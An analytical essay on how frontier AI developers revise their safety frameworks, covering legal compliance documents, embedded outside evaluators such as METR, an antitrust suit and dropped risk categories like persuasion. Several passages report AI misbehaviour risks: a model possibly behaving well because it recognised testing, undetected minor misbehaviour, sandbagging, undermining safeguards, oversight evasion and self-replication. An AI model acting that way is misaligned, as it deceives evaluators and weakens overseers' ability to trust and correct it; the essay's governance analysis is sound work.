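Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document covering their legal duties. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025), and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026). Both companies also keep their older, better-known frameworks.

Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents the law requires. Those documents must cover topics such as incident reporting, which would clutter a policy about dangerous abilities. A company may also want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. If every ambitious goal became legally binding, companies would probably set fewer of them, as online platforms did when Europe began to audit their promises on disinformation.

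But the split makes it harder to know which promises a company has to keep. California's duty to comply applies to the company's "frontier AI framework", and a company can argue that the term covers only the compliance document. It could then weaken its voluntary policy without giving a legal justification, or ignore the policy without breaking the duty to comply. If OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the promise may not be legally binding.

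In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Report and gave no reason on its policy page. If the policy were its legal framework and the change were material, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. It probably didn't have to, because its legal framework is a separate compliance document.

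The Attorney General could dispute this. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells people about its voluntary policy. If Anthropic claimed to follow the policy while ignoring it, calling the policy voluntary would be a poor defence. No court appears to have decided whether one company can have two frameworks under the law.

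Anthropic's compliance document commits it to slightly more than California requires. Zhu notes that the document repeats the 30-day rule almost word for word and adds a change log. But earlier versions are gone from Anthropic's portal, so the binding document is harder to follow over time than the voluntary one.

### The precedent of a privacy policy

American regulators have dealt before with a company that rewrote a published promise. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 the company began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to customers who had given their details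 under the old one.

The FTC made three charges:

- Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their information while the old promise was in force.
- It had acted unfairly by applying the weaker policy to information it had already collected.
- It had deceived customers again by failing to notify them of the change, as the old policy had promised.

Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to apply future changes of this kind to old data unless customers actively consented. This consent rule became the standard warning to companies that rewrite their privacy policies. In February 2024, FTC staff extended the warning to AI companies that quietly change their terms to train models on customers' data.

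It is much less clear that the precedent could apply to a risk framework. The unfairness charge worked because Gateway still held information that customers had given it in reliance on the old promise. Most commitments in a risk framework are about models the company has not built yet. The FTC can also call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and a customer who chose Anthropic because of its promise to pause can cancel the subscription. The people most at risk from a weaker biological safeguard may never have been customers.

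The two charges of deception would apply more easily to AI frameworks. A company that advertises a safeguard and doesn't apply it has misled its customers, whichever of its documents contains the promise. The charge about notification could also apply when a company changes its framework without announcing it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to be open about changes to their approach, and a company that hides the fact that it has weakened its framework arguably breaks that promise. But the company made the promise to governments and the public, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to people buying the product.

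The FTC probably could not challenge Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment on any of these grounds, because the company announced the change and applied it to future models. The Gateway precedent is more useful for exposing hidden changes than for stopping open ones. However, an FTC order can restrict a company's later revisions for many years, so a company that had already lost a case could be blocked from weakening its framework again. The FTC does not appear to have tried this with an AI risk framework.

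### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's policy has so far rarely required outside review of its Risk Reports. GovAI explains that version 3.0 required one only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", meaning it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that could affect international security. Anthropic's oversight trust could also have asked for a review of the August 2026 report but did not, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Separately, a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

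The reviews that took place were therefore largely Anthropic's choice. METR carried out the main ones. In a 2025 pilot, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's reports. It agreed with the overall conclusion each time but found real faults in the argument.

The first was a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR worried that the model might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

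In May, METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated AI research in the February Risk Report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because better evidence had appeared since the report, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

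METR wrote two versions of this review, one based on the report it first received and one based on Anthropic's planned corrections. It published both and recommended the first to readers. This is useful because readers can see what Anthropic got wrong before an outsider pointed it out. A single review of the corrected report would have made Anthropic's original work look better than it was.

The August report led to the most important disagreement, over whether Anthropic had already crossed its AI research threshold by July. On 5 November METR published its view that this was plausible, five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. METR's view may not have prompted the declaration, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon make one. METR had also been working with Anthropic's staff for some time, so either could have influenced the other.

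The same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the study shows the limits of such reviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

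These reviews can expose a false or badly supported claim about risk. They are less useful against the weakening of a framework, because METR assessed whether the models were dangerous, not whether Anthropic had promised less than before. A reviewer could correctly conclude that the risk was low just after the company had dropped an important safeguard.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

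In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic began its outside review with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds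 its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. The terms in the table come from the companies' and evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

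| Matter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can have removed | Material in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
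| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Its opinion of each redaction | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

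Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Other researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and researchers from another group, Nightingale, had warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Still, Apollo could discuss the limits publicly while the pilot was running, a right that earlier evaluators often lacked.

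Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. By early 2026, METR had started to move away from such terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR called the lack of a company veto "a meaningful improvement" but warned that the pilot behind the report was not designed to provide robust accountability.

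Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that under one of its newer conditions, OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is standard and sensible for a security flaw, since attackers could exploit it before it is fixed. It is less sensible when the finding is that the company has broken a promise, because the company could use the delay to rewrite the promise, and its conduct would then match the new text when the finding appeared. An assessor could guard against this by always naming the framework version in force when it made the finding.

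### Money and friendships

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves. OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined.

Anthropic has chosen a more expensive route with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. But Accenture also helps companies and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's success and perhaps in staying on good terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic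 acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators, and it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

METR's ties are more personal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw, and that METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

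The objection about friendships is fair, but METR's record suggests it is not too close to Anthropic to criticise it. METR said publicly that a Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold it had not yet declared. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, though METR would presumably tell people.

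GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Of the arrangements in the table, only METR's at Anthropic is continuous. Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. That gives people above management a chance to act, much as INPO's letter to the board did at Peach Bottom.

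Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator block a release or a revision. Evaluators can expose gaps between a framework and what the company does, which nobody could find by comparing published texts. They could also report that a safeguard had lapsed months before the company removed it from its framework.

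### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

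American antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own but not to agree with its rivals to do so. The subscribers' case looks weak if they can point only to public statements, because several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing on anything. Private talks about a common pace would be riskier for the companies. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered *AI & Antitrust*, a US Chamber of Commerce survey from November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

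The suit does not stop, expose or record the weakening of a framework. It may even encourage one kind of weakening, because companies have been replacing promises they could keep alone with promises that depend on their rivals. Anthropic moved its strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and OpenAI has proposed common limits on training. Companies would probably have to talk to one another to put either into practice, and the suit gives their lawyers a reason to advise against it. A company's promise to pause on its own carries much less antitrust risk.

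## Which risk categories are removed, and what predicts it

When a company removes a whole risk category from its framework, the framework no longer commits it to testing for that risk. The leading companies have done this only a few times. In the clearest case, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. This is the risk that a model could change what people believe or do on a large scale. In July, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed harmful manipulation, a nearly identical risk, as one of four that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

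Legal duties best explain which categories companies have added since then. No factor explains the removals nearly as well.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's five criteria

In 2023 OpenAI graded persuasion on the same four levels as its other categories. A model was rated medium if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, high if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually took a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce it with almost none.

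OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2 because it did not meet the five criteria for tracking a category. The company did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI ability to severe harm | Yes at the old critical level, where a model could manipulate officials or whole electorates |
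| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly. Tests can show whether a model changes minds in conversation, but not whether it could swing an election |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful. A manipulated election may cause neither |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Probably. Propaganda is old, but nobody could afford tailored conversations with millions of people |
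| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Usually not, but possibly at the critical level |

OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, so severity was probably the main objection. That objection is reasonable for a model that writes good opinion pieces, because bad arguments don't usually cause thousands of deaths.

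This argument is much weaker for a model at the old critical level. Someone with such a model might talk officials into handing over military secrets or starting a war, which could easily be severe enough to qualify. The harm might also be hard to undo, because the people the model persuaded might not want it undone. OpenAI accepted a similarly indirect path to harm for AI self-improvement, which it still tracks even though it calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict".

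OpenAI also wrote the criteria, drawing partly on Meta's framework, in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they are not an independent test of its decision.

OpenAI could have downgraded persuasion instead of removing it. Version 2 created a lower tier of "research categories" for dangers that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion seems to belong there, but OpenAI left it out. OpenAI mainly dropped the danger of influencing the public and kept some other parts of the old category. In 2023, that category included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. Version 2 mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under "undermining safeguards", both of which are research categories.

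### Usage rules in place of tests

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now deals with persuasion in three other ways. It uses the Model Spec to set out how its models should behave, restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

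The experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that it "ignores context", since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies would give a risk less priority just as their models came close to posing it.

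One safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the change because persuasion is hard to test before release and, in his view, vaguer and less clearly harmful than weapons or hacking. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn cite Cornell and MIT research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

The researcher is right that testing before release cannot show how much damage an influence campaign will do, because that depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But OpenAI could still use tests to learn how much monitoring a model needs before anyone starts to misuse it. OpenAI's substitute also covers only part of the danger, because usage rules apply to customers and do little about a model that manipulates people on its own initiative.

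Google DeepMind kept the category narrow. As Flynn and colleagues explain, a model reaches Google's threshold only if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result, so ordinary persuasive writing doesn't count. The threshold is vague, and outsiders would struggle to tell when a model had crossed it, but it shows that OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a category without treating every good argument as potentially catastrophic.

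The European code defines harmful manipulation more broadly, as the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. The code's other three named risks are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on METR's website, uses the same four risks and has companies look for others.

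OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for its legal duties, but so far it has restored the category in little more than name. The framework mentions influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to them "exploratory", however, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It defines three tiers of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so there is no manipulation threshold for a model to cross.

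### Changes of category at five companies

The table chronologically lists the risk categories that the five companies added, removed or demoted. Demoting a category means moving it to a tier with weaker consequences.

| Date | Company | Category | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomous replication | Demoted to a checkpoint that prompts more tests | It is a step on the way to more dangerous autonomy |
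| October 2024 | Anthropic | AI research | Added | Could speed up AI development unpredictably |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy | Removed | None in the announcement |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Added alongside biology | None in the announcement |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive reasoning | Added as exploratory | A model might undermine human control |
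| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion | Removed | Does not fit the criteria; other policies cover it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Demoted to research | Impossible to study fully without classified information |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replication and long-range autonomy | Demoted to research | Threat models not mature enough |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Underperforming on purpose in tests; undermining safeguards | Added as research | Could defeat the protections OpenAI relies on |
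| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Added | Builds on Google's own research |
| December 2025 | xAI | Oversight evasion in internal use | Added | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | List of further abilities to watch | Removed | None |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Harmful manipulation | Tiers added to the compliance document | None specific to manipulation |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive reasoning | Higher threshold dropped; lower one given firmer duties | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
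| April 2026 | Meta | Loss of control | Added | Models act with greater autonomy |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Harmful manipulation; loss of control | Added to the legal document | Legal requirements |

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation for demoting nuclear weapons. It said that building one takes classified expertise, scarce material and special equipment, so the company cannot study the whole danger outside a classified setting. It did not suggest that the harm would be too small. OpenAI promised to prioritize nuclear research and consult the US government, and it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. The demotion looks reasonable because OpenAI explained what it could not do and kept working on the rest.

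The demotion of replication is harder to defend. OpenAI's old autonomy category covered a model that could survive and copy itself outside the company, as well as one that could do AI research. In version 2, OpenAI kept only the research part as a tracked category. If a model gains the ability to replicate, OpenAI's listed "potential response" is to make replication a tracked category, so the company would be writing its thresholds after it needed them.

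OpenAI also dropped a standing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had yet categorized. It now reviews its categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". The old process required the company to look for that information. OpenAI does not discuss this change in its explanation of the category changes.

Google removed its original autonomy threshold in version 2.0 of its framework. That threshold was for a model that could acquire money and computing power and use them to run copies of itself. Version 2.0 also added thresholds for deceptive reasoning, which address a related danger, but a model might be able to fool its monitors without being able to acquire the resources to run itself, or the reverse.

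Anthropic's list covered abilities that "could pose serious risks" but had no clear threshold yet. It named cyber operations. Zhu found no mention of the list's removal in Anthropic's long account of version 3.0. A week after that version took effect, Anthropic revised the tiers for all four risk categories in its compliance document. These seem likely to be the four categories in the European code. If so, Anthropic still has rules for cyberattack, though in a less prominent place. But the list was also meant to cover dangers not yet named in any law, and it has no obvious replacement.

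### Two bans on military use

Two other removals did not involve risk frameworks, but they help to test the explanations because the companies' interests were unusually clear.

When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, it removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted simple principles that people could remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. In June 2025, the department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

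In 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google's new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any particular use.

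Both companies had a large potential customer that the old rule excluded. Neither had a measurement problem, because a company can turn down a weapons contract without running a laboratory test. OpenAI's change also shows a weakness in relying on usage rules to address persuasion. Those rules are outside the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can rewrite them without the Safety Advisory Group review that a change to the framework requires.

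### Five explanations that fit only some of the cases

The table contains six clear removals or demotions: two at Anthropic, one at Google and three at OpenAI. A good predictor should fit most of them but not the categories that companies added or kept.

Difficulty of measurement could explain four of the six cases. OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear weapons and autonomy are mostly about what it cannot yet study or model, the anonymous researcher made the same point about persuasion, and Anthropic's list was defined as abilities without a clear threshold. The explanation fits Google's autonomy category less well, because Google researchers had already published tests of whether a model could spread by itself. A bigger problem is that companies keep adding categories that are just as hard to measure. Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped it, although nobody had found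 an easy way to measure it in the meantime. Difficulty of measurement therefore seems to be a respectable reason for a company to drop a category, but not one that forces it to.

A more worrying explanation, and the one Bogen had in mind, would be that companies remove a category when its threshold is close or burdensome to meet. OpenAI's removal of persuasion offers some support for this. OpenAI had already rated several models medium risk for persuasion, and in its tests the best of them wrote more persuasive replies than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of people on an online debating forum. The category was also already affecting a product. In February 2025, two months before removing it, OpenAI said it would not yet offer the model behind its deep research tool to outside developers because it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion.

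By contrast, companies have come closest to their thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and none of the five has removed those categories from its main thresholds. OpenAI kept its cybersecurity category even after Astra reached the critical threshold. When a model nears a threshold, companies seem more likely to redefine the threshold, as Anthropic did with AI research, than to remove the category. Removing the category at that point would attract far more attention than rewording the threshold.

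Conflict with a product or a customer is the best explanation for the removal of the two military bans. It may have contributed to the removal of persuasion, and Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply "chasing revenues". It could also explain why OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy just as it was starting to sell agents that work independently. But it can't explain the demotion of nuclear weapons, because that category threatened no product. Google also sells chatbots and advertising, so it had as much reason as OpenAI to avoid a category for manipulation.

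Persuasion is the only good example of a company dropping a category that its rivals did not track, since none of the other four companies had such a category in April 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had rules on autonomy when Google removed its own. Google had added nuclear weapons only two months before OpenAI demoted them, and OpenAI and Google both tracked cyberattack when Anthropic dropped its list.

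Companies defend removing a risk category by saying that another policy covers it, but such coverage doesn't predict which category they will remove. The reason fits nearly every removal, because a large company can almost always find another document that touches on the same danger. For example, OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to make biological weapons, yet OpenAI still tracks biology as a risk category.

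### Voluntary promises under the threat of law

The remaining explanation is that companies drop the risk categories that no law requires them to cover. Economists have studied a more general version of this explanation since the 1990s, mostly as it applies to pollution.

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli consider a company that can either agree to voluntary measures or risk a law. Suppose that the law would arrive with probability *p* and would cost the company *L*. The company will accept voluntary measures that cost *V* if

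*V* ≤ *p* × *L*

If a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, the company will spend up to $60 million to avoid it. At a 10 per cent chance, it will spend no more than $10 million. How much it agrees to also depends on whether the company or the regulator has the stronger bargaining position. Both sides can gain from an agreement, because a company that chooses its own methods can often reach the same result more cheaply.

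John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett put the threat in the hands of the public in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens would like a stricter law, but organising a campaign for one costs them time and money. In a simplified form, they will campaign only if

*q* × (benefit under the law − benefit of the voluntary measures) > *K*

where *q* is the chance that the campaign succeeds and *K* is the cost of organising it. Companies therefore do just enough voluntarily to make a campaign not worth the trouble. The three economists tested this on toxic emissions in American states, and found that emissions fell faster where more people belonged to environmental groups.

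Both models predict that companies will promise less when the threat of legislation fades. But in the second model, companies act first and cannot reverse their measures, as when a factory installs a filter. A company can delete a promise from a risk framework at any time, so it could make one while a law seems likely and withdraw it once that threat has passed. Written promises should therefore follow changes in the threat of legislation more closely than investments in equipment do.

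The removals of early 2025 fit this prediction. California's governor had vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his vice-president warned at the Paris summit in February against excessive regulation. Google removed its autonomy category and its weapons pledge that month, and OpenAI revised its categories in April.

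The models are less informative about what happens once a law has passed. A company then has no law left to prevent, so it has less reason to promise anything beyond the legal minimum, and it will add whatever the law names. This fits the record since July 2025 fairly well. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all added manipulation in some form, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the documents they wrote for regulators. OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows California's law by including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Only one of the six removals came after the European code, and Anthropic's compliance document probably still covers the one ability the company is known to have listed under the removed category.

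This explanation has problems too. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, a month after the EU had agreed on its AI Act, when the threat of regulation was close to its height. The European threat was also growing in April 2025. The Act's introductory text already mentioned disinformation and self-replicating models as possible systemic risks, although companies had no duty to assess such risks until that August. OpenAI may still have expected the rules to be mild. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament were complaining at the time that the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation optional.

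Companies also added categories that no law yet required them to assess, such as AI research at Anthropic and deceptive reasoning at Google. Their own technical concerns probably explain those additions better than regulation does. Even Google's addition of manipulation may not have been a response to the code. Flynn and colleagues cite Google's research and do not mention European law. Google could also hardly have developed the whole category in the ten weeks after the code appeared, but drafts had been public for months, so it had time to prepare.

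A law can also lead companies to drop commitments. Online platforms dropped their fact-checking commitments just before those became subject to audit. The banks loosened their 1.5°C rule after American officials attacked them for belonging to a climate alliance at all, and neither economic model accounts for a government that punishes voluntary action. The AI code may have led companies to add categories instead of dropping them because a company that signs its safety chapter must assess all four named risks, whereas the platforms could choose which promises to sign.

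### How much six removals can prove

The six removals come from four revisions, because OpenAI made three of the removals in a single revision. The same people presumably decided on all three for overlapping reasons, so it is safer to count four independent decisions than six.

With so few decisions, an explanation can easily look good by chance. Suppose that each of the six explanations were worthless and had an even chance of fitting any given decision. One of them would fit all four with a probability of 1/16. The probability that at least one of the six would do so is

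1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The real situation is worse, because someone who already knows what happened can usually describe a case so that a favourite explanation fits. Several explanations also overlap. Persuasion was hard to measure, inconvenient for a product and absent from rivals' frameworks all at the same time, and nothing in the record can separate these influences.

Comparing OpenAI and Google on manipulation is more useful than any count, because the danger was the same and the dates were close. The comparison gives some reason to think that a legal duty matters more than how hard the risk is to measure. But the two companies also differ in their staff, products and research, and comparing only one pair of companies can't rule out those differences as explanations.

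OpenAI's next revision will better test whether legal duties protect a risk category from removal. Cybersecurity is now the most burdensome category for OpenAI, and both California and the EU require the company to assess it. If legal duties do protect it, OpenAI should keep cybersecurity in version 3, though it may well move the threshold. Persuasion is a harder case, because OpenAI already covers it on paper in its legal document and faces little outside pressure to restore it to the Preparedness Framework.
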